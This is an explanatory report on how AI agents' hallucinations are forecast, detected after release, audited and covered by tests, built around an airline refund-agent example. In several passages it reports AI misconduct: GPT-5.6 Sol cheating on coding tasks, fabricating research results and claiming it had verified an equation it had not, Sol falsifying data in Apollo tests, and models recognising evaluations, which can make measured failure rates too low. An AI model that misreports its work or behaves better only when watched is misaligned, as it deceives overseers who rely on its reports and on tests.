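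### The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI simulated its use in past GPT-5.5 conversations. It compared the results with a simulation of GPT-5.5 rather than GPT-5.5's real rates, so that flaws in the simulation would affect both models' results.

OpenAI forecast 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% less misreported work. It called these changes significant, but it used a lenient threshold of 0.1 and didn't adjust for testing many behaviours at once, so either could be due to chance. The 10% change would also be hard to confirm after release, because when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real rates, the median error for this group of behaviours was a factor of 1.5.

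OpenAI didn't consider the forecast increases in some behaviours particularly risky, noting that fabricated facts are very rare overall and that the judge for them has lower precision, so more of its flags are false alarms. That is a fair reason not to worry much about a small increase, but it would also be a reason to doubt a forecast decrease.

OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A company that wants to learn from its forecasts should therefore keep the old version of its pipeline or rerun the old forecast with the new version.

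The results for ChatGPT also don't carry over to other uses. In coding work inside OpenAI, Sol sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. While editing a research draft, it once wrote that it had computed and verified an equation, although it hadn't.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which would make the measured failure rate too low. To check how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label conversations as tests or real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those from ordinary test sets.

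Most of the tests were recognizable as tests from obvious clues in their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". An airline's tests might contain similar clues, for example a customer called Test User or a flight that left two years ago.

A model can be able to recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 27% of cases in one group of tests for deceptive behaviour, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

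Agent tests are harder to disguise as real work. In September 2026 OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Sol and Astra. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, but its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. The awareness therefore probably does not explain the improvement, unless Astra often recognised a test without writing so in its reasoning.

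The problem was worse in staged tests by Apollo Research, which examines models for deception. Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs on one task, compared with 36% for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in about half of the samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model, because it showed so much awareness and there was so little time for testing.

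### What a replay leaves out

Like a snapshot test, a replay produces only one new reply per conversation, so it can't show how the conversation would continue. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. The refund agent might still behave differently, for example by relying on its earlier mistakes in later replies.

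Tools are another difficulty, because the agent needs their results to finish its work but mustn't use live ones. OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools. For coding tasks, this model could use the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of online services. A judge then had to tell the real run from the simulated one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the model had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

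For the refund agent, the imitator would need the booking records as they were on the day of the conversation. It should also reproduce any timeout or empty result that the original agent received.

Customers' questions change as well. If the airline replays October's conversations, it will miss the questions customers ask during a December snowstorm. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of the weekly variation may have come from changes to ChatGPT's instructions during that time. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available, but this can't help when a new feature prompts new questions.

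Tests before release will miss very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. An airline replaying 10,000 conversations could only measure failures that are much more common.

An airline launching its first agent has no past agent conversations to replay. It could replay customers' chats with its human staff instead, although people may write differently to a machine. It could also run a small pilot first. Simulated customers are available from the start, but they have the weaknesses described earlier. Even for existing agents, the evidence is indirect, because the ChatGPT trial excluded business accounts and the interface companies use to build their own agents.

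### Forecasts by outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to have their conversations published in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Three GPT-5 models each wrote a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts this accurate are useful for roughly ranking behaviours by how common they are, but they are weak support for choosing one model over another.

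Some of the judges relied on the model's full reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see either. For the behaviours these judges labelled, the average error was a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

WildChat contains ordinary chats with older models, so an accurate forecast from it wouldn't show that the method works for agents with tools. An airline choosing between two models would do better to replay its own customers' chats with both, because those are closer to the conversations the agent will have.

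## How are hallucinations found once an agent is in use?

After release, the airline can see what customers really ask, but nobody has written down the correct answers in advance. It has five ways of finding hallucinations, which differ mainly in how soon they work and what they cost:

| Method | When the airline learns of the error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check each reply before sending it | Before the customer sees it | Slower replies, and some good ones held back |
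| Have a judge read finished conversations | Minutes to a day later | A judge run for every conversation |
| Have people review a sample | Days or weeks later | Reviewers' time |
| Collect complaints | When a customer notices, if ever | Little money, but the harm has already happened |
| Rerun tests when the model or an article changes | Soon after the change | Test runs, and someone to read the failures |

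Outsiders can also audit the live agent by asking it questions and checking the answers by hand.

### Checking a reply before the customer sees it

The delivery company DoorDash built a check of this kind for the chatbot that supports its couriers. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* that the first version used a more sophisticated checking model, which slowed the replies and cost too much. DoorDash replaced it with a two-step check. Software first measures how similar the reply is to passages in the help articles, and the reply passes if it closely matches one. Otherwise, a language model reads the reply alongside the articles and the conversation, and decides whether the articles support it.

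A reply that fails the check doesn't reach the courier. The chatbot can write a new reply, which also needs checking, or DoorDash can pass the conversation to a human agent. Jia and colleagues favour human agents because relatively few replies fail.

The first step keeps costs down, but it has the weakness of similarity checks described earlier. A reply with the wrong deadline could go out without the language model reading it.

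According to Jia and colleagues, the system cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They don't give the rates before and after, so hallucinations might have fallen from 10% of replies to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%.

Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, has explored a checker that also helps correct the agent's replies. A research article on Fin's website gives the example of a password reset, where the model might mention a text message when the documentation specifies an email. The checker points out the error and the model rewrites its answer. This can repeat several times, but each round makes the customer wait longer.

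Users of GOV.UK Chat found an average wait of 10.7 seconds acceptable in its pilots, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, although satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. The wait covers the whole process, including the check on the finished answer. The team is considering streaming, which displays the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. Users liked it, but the team would have to redesign some of its safety checks, presumably because a check on the finished answer comes too late if the user has already read part of it.

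Checks also raise false alarms. A check with the 97% specificity assumed earlier would hold back about 3% of sound replies. If the airline's agent wrote 100,000 replies a month and the airline passed every rejected one to its staff, the staff would handle almost 3,000 conversations unnecessarily.

### Would existing filters have stopped known failures?

Many companies buy a ready-made filter instead of building their own check. To find out how well such filters work, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues at Giskard, a company that tests AI agents, collected publicly reported failures (*RealHarm*, 2025). They reviewed more than 700 incidents and selected 68 conversations with enough published text to replay. Misinformation or fabrication was the largest category, accounting for more than a third of the incidents.

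They also wrote a corrected version of each conversation, in which the agent behaves properly. They then ran both versions through ten filters and, for comparison, three general language models with instructions describing the kinds of harm to look for. A good filter would flag all 68 originals and none of the corrected versions. The table shows five of the filters and one of the language models:

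| Filter | Originals flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 61 | 5 |

The filters would have flagged between 10% and 76% of these failures, and the filter that caught the most also flagged half of the sound conversations. These results cover all kinds of harm. The filters probably did worse on false statements alone, because Le Jeune and colleagues note that a filter without reliable sources will miss factual errors. Several of these products mainly detect insults, threats and similar content, which a polite message with the wrong refund deadline doesn't contain.

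GPT-4o did much better, but some of the incidents were famous, such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, and the model may have read about them in training. It also takes longer and costs more to run than a simple filter. The sample is small and leaves out failures that companies kept private, and the filters date from early 2025. Still, an airline that buys a general content filter shouldn't expect it to stop hallucinations about refunds unless the filter has the refund article.

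### Reading live conversations

A judge that reads conversations after they end can be larger and slower, because no customer is waiting for it. DoorDash's judge checks, among other things, whether the chatbot retrieved the right article and answered accurately. Jia and colleagues developed it after reading thousands of transcripts by hand. The judge first answers open questions about the chatbot's conversations, which can reveal problems that nobody had listed. When a problem comes up often, the team turns it into a fixed question or rule for monitoring later conversations.

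People still read a random sample of transcripts, and DoorDash uses their verdicts to keep the judge calibrated. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how human review also led to one of the chatbot's largest changes. Reviewers of early launches noticed that the chatbot misread data fields and suggested policies that didn't exist. The team suspected that the chatbot was receiving too much raw data about each case. They built a judge for this kind of hallucination, checked it against human labels, and used simulated customers to test dozens of ways of condensing the data.

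Hallucinations in the simulations fell by 90%. Warne and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to real conversations, where DoorDash runs the same evaluations. This is encouraging evidence for testing with simulated customers. But both results rely on the same judge, so they omit any hallucination it can't recognise.

A judge can also become less accurate as the agent and its customers change. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* describes labelling a new sample by hand every few weeks and comparing the labels with the judge's verdicts. When they differed, the team changed the judge's instructions or its underlying model.

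The share of answers people can review depends on how many questions the agent receives. GOV.UK Chat received 23,838 questions in its web pilot, and the team scored 1,084 of the answers by hand, or under 5%. In a later pilot with 2,670 questions, they reviewed about half. Automated monitoring also runs continuously and flags possible problems for people to review, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat*.

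Intercom's agent, Fin, resolves close to 2 million queries a week for almost 8,000 companies, according to *Announcing Monitors*. At three minutes per conversation, reviewing just 1% of those would take 1,000 hours a week. Intercom therefore lets each company choose which conversations to review and what to score them on. A company that reviewed only conversations that look suspicious would never learn what its judge misses.

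### Estimating what the judge misses

Suppose the refund agent has 100,000 conversations in a month, and the judge flags 4,000 of them. Reviewers read a random sample of 400 flagged conversations and confirm a hallucination in 30% of them. They also read a random sample of 1,000 conversations that the judge passed and find hallucinations in five.

| | Conversations | Reviewed | With a hallucination | Estimated total |
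|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 400 | 120 (30%) | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 96,000 | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 480 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,400 | 125 | 1,680 |

About 1.7% of conversations, or 1,680, contain a hallucination, and the judge flags 1,200 of them (71%). If the reviewers had read only flagged conversations, the airline would have reported a rate of 1.2% and missed the other 480.

Counting only confirmed flags could also make the agent seem to improve when the judge has become worse at detecting hallucinations. Suppose the airline changes the judge's instructions the following month, and the judge now flags only 2,000 conversations. Of these, 900 contain a hallucination, while another 780 conversations with hallucinations go unflagged. The total is still 1,680, but if the airline counted only the confirmed flags, it would report that hallucinations had fallen by a quarter.

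The estimate of 480 missed hallucinations is uncertain because it depends on five conversations. The 95% interval for 5 in 1,000 is 0.16% to 1.16%, or about 160 to 1,120 missed hallucinations. The judge may therefore be catching anywhere from 52% to 88% of hallucinations, and this range doesn't include the smaller uncertainty in the 1,200.

Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on conversations that the judge passed, even though almost all of these are fine. With 1,400 reviews, the airline would get the most precise total by reading about 1,100 passed conversations and 300 flagged ones. The example's split of 1,000 and 400 is close to that and gives a margin of error of about ±0.46 percentage points. Reading 1,400 randomly chosen conversations without using the judge would take the same 70 hours, at three minutes each, but would give a margin of ±0.67 points.

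A second person should check the five hallucinations found in the unflagged sample, because a reviewer who wrongly marked 1 in 200 hallucination-free conversations would produce about five false findings.

### Why complaints undercount

Customers complain about an answer only if they doubt it, and many don't. Some early users of GOV.UK Chat thought its answers couldn't be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Others believed that an answer would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, or that they would spot any mistake. In response, the team explained hallucinations to people before they used the service. An airline's customers may trust its website in the same way.

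Few people check the answers AI gives them. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links in its answers. The true share may be lower, since people tend to overstate how careful they are. BBC research from 2025 found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, rising to almost half among those under 35. Checking isn't easy either. In American research from the same year, only 24% of people who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true.

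The losses at each step multiply. If a quarter of the customers in the 1,680 hallucinated conversations checked the answer, all of them found the error, and one in ten of them complained, the airline would receive 42 complaints. If it treated complaints as a count of its hallucinations, it would estimate a rate of 0.04% instead of 1.7%.

Customers are also more likely to complain about some errors than others. A customer whose refund doesn't arrive on the promised day will probably write in, but one who is wrongly told that her fare is non-refundable may accept it, in which case she loses €212 and the airline never finds out. Tests built from conversations that users flagged, like OpenAI's, also tend to miss errors that users don't notice.

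A drop in complaints is therefore weak evidence that an agent has improved, but a single complaint can be very useful. Users exposed Cursor's invented login policy by writing about it in public. The airline should look up the trace behind each complaint, then search for the same error in conversations where nobody complained.

### When the model or an article changes

An agent that worked well last week can start to hallucinate after a seemingly unrelated change. Scherzinger reported such a case on Intercom's user forum in *FIN suddenly hallucinates and no longer responds correctly*. A reply suggested looking for unexpected content in the agent's sources and checking whether the company's guidance also applied inside Fin's newly introduced "tasks". This is only one user's report, but it shows why a company should keep a dated record of every change to its agent.

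An alert can start the tests automatically. At DoorDash, any edit to the chatbot's instructions triggers a set of predefined tests, and a version that fails doesn't go live. The company's newer system can run more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes. The airline could also trigger tests whenever somebody edits a help article or the provider replaces the model. If the old article was wrong, the airline should also find the recent conversations that relied on it and write to those customers.

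But an alert works only if something in the system changes. Nobody edited the airline's outdated refund article, so no alert would have gone off. The airline could give every article an expiry date, after which somebody has to confirm that it is still true. That takes staff time, but it would limit how long an outdated promise stays in use.

### Journalists audit news answers

Outsiders can check an agent's answers to questions they ask it, even though they can't see its traces or its real conversations. The largest published audit of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. It involved 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages.

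The broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and the organisers didn't choose them to provoke mistakes. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, and those that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

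In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

| | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

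The 20% accuracy figure is closer to a hallucination rate than the 45%, which can include answers that lack context but contain nothing false. The sourcing figure includes many grounding errors, but also answers with no sources at all.

Which assistant looks worst also depends on which problems the auditors count. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. But all four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

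Outdated information was one of the most common faults. In late May 2025, Copilot's answer to a Dutch broadcaster named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death as 21 April. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added.

Among answers that the BBC collected, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The two rounds used different questions, and the first used paid versions of some assistants, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names helps prevent reviewers from favouring one company, but they could still judge all the assistants harshly.

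These assistants have since changed. ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the report came out. The EBU (2025) wrote in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

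A different test, from August 2026, had more favourable results. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question, quoted by Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, was why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv. Every chatbot caught the false claim, as it was Russia that had shelled the monastery. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly corrected such falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test doesn't show how far the assistants have improved on the EBU's questions, which were ordinary questions with no planted falsehoods.

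If an audit asks each question only once, its results can also depend on when it is run. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, and staff assessed the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated figures as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent. The airline could easily copy this method by asking its own agent 22 important questions every morning and having someone check any answer that changes.

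### Lawyers audit legal research tools

The EBU study tested general assistants. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested tools that, like the airline's agent, answer from a specialised collection of documents. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell these tools to lawyers, and both had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations.

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 legal questions. They registered them publicly before testing so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the questions that produced errors. Some were ordinary research questions, while others concerned recent changes in the law or contained a false premise. The researchers entered every question and scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim.

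| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without access to legal documents. But Ask Practical Law AI kept its rate down partly by not fully answering most questions. Westlaw's answers had more room for mistakes because they averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

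Many of the errors were hard to spot because the cited cases existed. Westlaw's tool claimed that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which a state court can't do on a question of federal law. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a judge who never existed, it cited a real case that a different judge had decided. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true of this answer only in the sense that the linked case existed.

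To test their scoring, the researchers had a fourth person independently label 48 of the answers using only the written instructions. This person agreed with the original scorers 85% of the time. That is good agreement for difficult legal questions, but small differences between tools could still come from the scoring. The gap between Westlaw's 33% and Lexis+ AI's 17% is too large to be explained by scoring differences.

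The results describe the tools as they were between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests to test Westlaw's tool and agreed only after Magesh and colleagues had published their first results. Until then, the only Thomson Reuters product in the audit was the more limited Ask Practical Law AI, so the audit missed the tool that turned out to hallucinate most.

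## How is the coverage of a test programme measured?

The usefulness of a coverage figure depends on what the testers chose to count. An audit of legal research tools, for example, covered every question on its list, but its first round left out the tool that hallucinated most.

There is no standard list of what an agent's tests should cover. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that conventional measures, such as the share of a program's code that the tests run, don't capture which tools an agent chooses or how it works through a task. Practitioners use their own judgement instead, for example by grouping similar questions or sampling agents' action sequences, which makes it hard to compare testing across projects.

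Suppose the airline measures its suite of 2,000 test conversations in five ways:

| What the airline counts | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure types tried | Types with at least one test ÷ types on the list | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Help articles exercised | Articles retrieved in at least one test ÷ all articles | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Tool paths exercised | Different sequences of tool calls seen ÷ estimated number possible | 18 of 60 (30%) |
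| Clusters of user questions reached | Clusters with at least one test ÷ all clusters | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Real traffic that resembles a test | Sampled real questions close to some test ÷ all sampled questions | 8,700 of 10,000 (87%) |

All five figures describe the same tests. The airline could truthfully advertise 90% coverage, but its developers would learn more from the 30%.

### Failure types and help articles

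The list of failure types could be the five kinds of hallucination described earlier. If the suite has no tests for plans that rely on a made-up fact, the count shows that gap. But a type counts as covered after only one test, and failures nobody has thought of don't lower the score because they aren't on the list. Before Transluce's testers found o3's imaginary laptop, a suite could have scored 100% without testing for anything like it.

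Counting articles shows which parts of the knowledge base the tests never use. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, apply the idea to chunks, the passages into which software splits a knowledge base before retrieval:

chunk coverage = different chunks retrieved in at least one test ÷ all chunks

In one example, a system answers a question about revenue growth from the chunks it retrieves, and its answer gets a perfect faithfulness score. But if the knowledge base has 100 chunks and every test retrieves the same three, the test suite has covered only 3% of the knowledge base.

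Testers can calculate chunk coverage without knowing any correct answers, and a language model can then write questions aimed at the unused chunks. Kim and colleagues tried this on patient records and four collections of financial documents. On the patient records, questions picked because they retrieved new chunks reached half of the attainable coverage in 248 tests, while randomly picked questions took 530.

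The method also found faults earlier than random picks did. On a 0-to-1 scale of how early faults appear, its score for unsupported answers was 10% to 21% higher on the financial documents, but less than 1% higher on the patient records. Part of this gain comes from the definition of a fault. Kim and colleagues counted two failures as one fault if they involved nearly the same chunks, so a method that looks for new chunks will tend to find failures that count as separate faults sooner.

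The airline shouldn't aim for 100% coverage. Kim and colleagues retrieved only 13% to 38% of the chunks even when they used every available question, which meant thousands per collection. Some chunks are also boilerplate that no customer needs.

An article can also be retrieved without being tested. If retrieval returns the flexible-fare article for a customer with a non-refundable ticket, that article counts as covered even if the agent's answer is wrong. The figure leaves out questions that no article answers.

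### Tools and tool paths

*AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the number of tools that the tests call at least once, divided by the number available. The refund agent has three tools, so one conversation in which it looks up a booking, issues a refund and sends an email gives 100% tool coverage.

Path coverage is more demanding because it counts different sequences of actions. Nobody can list every sequence an agent might produce, so the total must be estimated. As a result, discovering a new path can raise the estimated total so much that coverage falls.

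Paths defined this way also leave out what the tools returned. In the Lisbon conversation, the agent looked up the booking, called the refund tool and wrote its reply. It would have taken the same path if the refund had succeeded. The airline should therefore record each tool's result as part of the path, so that a refund call returning "pending approval" counts separately from one returning success.

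Tests can run a path without checking what happens there. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten large open-source agents, focusing on the code that reads the model's output and acts on it. On average, the projects' own tests ran 41% of the branches in this code. When the researchers planted small faults in it, the tests caught only 34% of them.

Those tests check conventional software, so we can learn little from them about invented vouchers. But the airline could also plant a fault by changing "10 working days" to "5 working days" in a copy of the refund article, then rerun the suite. If every test still passes, the suite uses the article without checking the deadline.

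### Common questions and real traffic

To find clusters, software turns last month's questions into embeddings and groups those that lie close together. The airline can then see which common subjects have no tests, without relying on its developers to think of them. Measured coverage depends on how finely the software groups the questions. One test about the Lisbon flight could count as covering a large "refunds" cluster that involves dozens of different rules. If the airline split its 40 clusters into 400, its coverage could fall from 90% to 30% without any change to the tests.

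The traffic measure checks how far each real question is from the nearest test, without using the clusters. *Persona Generators* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated users. It places invented personas in a space of user characteristics, picks random points in that space and calculates the share of points within a set distance of at least one persona. If the airline uses real questions instead of random points, common questions count for more.

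But someone has to choose the distance, and a large one makes any suite's coverage look high. You also can't tell from a question's wording whether the refund tool will time out, so the airline could cover 87% of its traffic without ever testing a tool failure.

### A grid of 384 situations

A grid avoids some of these problems by combining several lists. The airline might choose four factors:

| Factor | Values |
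|---|---|
| Topic (8) | Refunds, cancellations, change fees, baggage, seats, delays, special assistance, travel documents |
| Answer in the help articles (4) | Present, absent, conflicting, outdated |
| Tool outcome (4) | Success, error, empty result marked "ok", "pending approval" |
| Customer (3) | Clear, vague, insists on a false claim |

This gives 8 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 384 cells, and 2,000 conversations would allow about five in each. The airline should first remove any cells that can't occur, such as a tool error on a question that needs no tool, because otherwise coverage could never reach 100%.

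Grids quickly become too large to test in full. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combined 126 statements about an agent's rules with 91 ways of altering a test. This produced 11,466 combinations, but a run could try only 400 of them.

Pairwise testing is a way to choose a small part of the grid. Every pair of values from two different factors has to appear together in at least one test. The airline's grid contains 128 such pairs, and each test covers six of them. At least 32 tests are necessary, because there are 8 × 4 = 32 ways to combine a topic with a state of the articles and each test contains only one. With a suitable arrangement, 32 tests are also enough. The four tests on refunds could be:

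| Answer in the articles | Tool outcome | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Success | Clear |
| Absent | Error | Vague |
| Conflicting | Empty result marked "ok" | Insists on a false claim |
| Outdated | "Pending approval" | Clear |

The other seven topics get four tests each, with the values combined differently. If the airline added the customer's language as a fifth factor with four values, the grid would grow to 1,536 cells, but 32 tests could still cover every pair of values.

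However, a pairwise suite misses many failures that occur only when three particular values appear together. Suppose the agent falsely confirms a refund only when the tool returns "pending approval" and the customer insists that a colleague has already approved it. In the table above, the "pending approval" test has a clear customer, so the agent passes. The 32 tests can include at most 128 of the grid's 368 combinations of three values, and covering all 368 would take at least 128 tests.

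How much this matters depends on how many factors typically combine to cause a failure. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, studies from 1999 to 2004 found that most software failures involved one or two factors, progressively fewer involved three or more, and nearly all involved no more than six. NIST therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. For the airline, which has only four factors, that would mean testing the whole grid.

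Those studies were of conventional software, which usually fails every time the same conditions occur. An agent may hallucinate in only 1 of 20 identical conversations, so a single run would probably miss the failure. With 2,000 conversations, the airline could run each of the 32 pairwise tests about 60 times, or each of the 384 cells about five times. Repeating the pairwise tests is better for finding occasional failures, while running every cell is better for finding those that need an unusual combination.

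### Both sides of a rule

A single cell can also contain cases that need different answers. Refunds above €200 need staff approval, so the airline tests a refund of €212, and the agent correctly explains that staff must approve it. An agent that gives every customer this explanation would pass the test, but it would mislead a customer who is owed €180. The airline therefore needs to test refunds both above and below €200.

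Dai and colleagues found that open-source agent projects rarely test such boundaries. Lin and colleagues built a method that does, by talking to an agent, extracting the rules it mentions and writing tests for those rules. They compared it with AgentEval, an earlier method, on the airline agent from τ³-bench, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier. A language model with access to the agent's instructions counted the boundaries each suite reached. The researchers also made eight faulty copies of the agent, each with one altered rule, to see whether the tests would detect the change.

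| Method | Tests | Boundaries reached | Tested on both sides | Faulty agents detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaT² | 300 | 75 | 13 | 8 of 8 |
| AgentEval | 90 | 71 | 7 | 5 of 8 |

AdaT² wrote more than three times as many tests but reached only four more boundaries, so the number of tests is a poor guide to coverage. The extra tests were still useful. AgentEval missed three of the faults mainly because it had few or no tests of the altered rules. Both methods did worse on a shop agent, where AdaT² detected four of eight faults and AgentEval two.

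Both suites tested most of their boundaries on only one side. As Lin and colleagues point out, such tests can't show whether the agent distinguishes between the two sides.

### Which situations should count most?

So far, every cell in the grid has counted equally. A vague question about seats with an outdated article and a broken tool has the same weight as an everyday question about refunds. The airline could give each cell a weight instead:

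weighted coverage = total weight of the tested cells ÷ total weight of all cells

The weight could be the cell's share of real conversations. To account for harm, the airline could multiply that share by what a false answer typically costs the customer. Suppose it estimates the following:

| Situation | Cells | Share of conversations | Cost of a false answer | Share of harm weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
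| Answer present, tool succeeds | 24 | 90% | €10 | 45% |
| Answer present, tool doesn't succeed | 72 | 4% | €150 | 30% |
| Answer absent, conflicting or outdated, tool succeeds | 72 | 5% | €60 | 15% |
| Problems with both | 216 | 1% | €200 | 10% |

One tester's suite of everyday questions covers only the first row, and another's suite of difficult situations covers only the last.

| Suite | Equal weight | Weighted by traffic | Weighted by harm |
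|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 6% | 90% | 45% |
| Difficult situations | 56% | 1% | 10% |

The everyday suite has almost complete coverage when measured by traffic, but very little when measured by cells. The airline can also use the weights to decide what to test next. Adding the second row to the everyday suite would raise its traffic coverage by only 4 points, but would raise its harm coverage from 45% to 75%.

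These harm weights assume that false answers are equally likely in every cell, which is wrong. In the broken-tool tests described earlier, agents did worst when the tool appeared to have worked. The airline should therefore update the weights as its test results come in.

It is better to report coverage figures separately than to combine them into one. *AgentAssay* combines them with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any figure is zero. For the airline's original five figures, the geometric mean is 68% and the ordinary average is 72%. A reader who saw only one of these averages could not tell that the suite covers only 30% of the tool paths.

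### Auditing someone else's test set

An airline that buys or downloads a test set needs to know what the set leaves out. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way to find these gaps in tests for unsafe tool calls, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

The SafeAudit method first generates new situations in two steps. A language model reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and lists realistic sequences of calls, noting where each could go wrong. One example starts with the request "Forward the Q3 Financials to the billing head." The agent searches the contacts and finds two billing heads, one of them an outside contractor. It picks the first result without asking and sends the file to the contractor.

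In the second step, the model turns each pattern into concrete test cases with different users and business settings. Some users sound rushed, while others tell the agent not to check with them. For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues generated 25 patterns for each environment, such as email or travel, and 20 cases from each pattern, for 500 cases per environment.

The audit then uses the existing test set to write safety rules. For each of its cases, a language model writes a rule that would prevent the failure, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". Software and a human reviewer reduce these to a short list, usually of 7 to 20 rules. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and run the new cases. Any case that the agent now handles safely drops out. The cases that are still unsafe at the end count as uncovered:

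uncovered rate = new cases still unsafe after all the rules ÷ all new cases

Two failures can be treated as essentially the same if the same rule prevents both. If the rules from the old test set don't prevent a new failure, the old set probably didn't contain anything like it.

Chen and colleagues audited four environments from each of three safety benchmarks. They later tested stronger models in five environments from one of the benchmarks.

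| Agent's model | Environments | Uncovered rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 12.8% to 78.0% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12 | 5.6% to 63.2% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10.2% to 34.6% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 6.6% to 13.4% | 9% |

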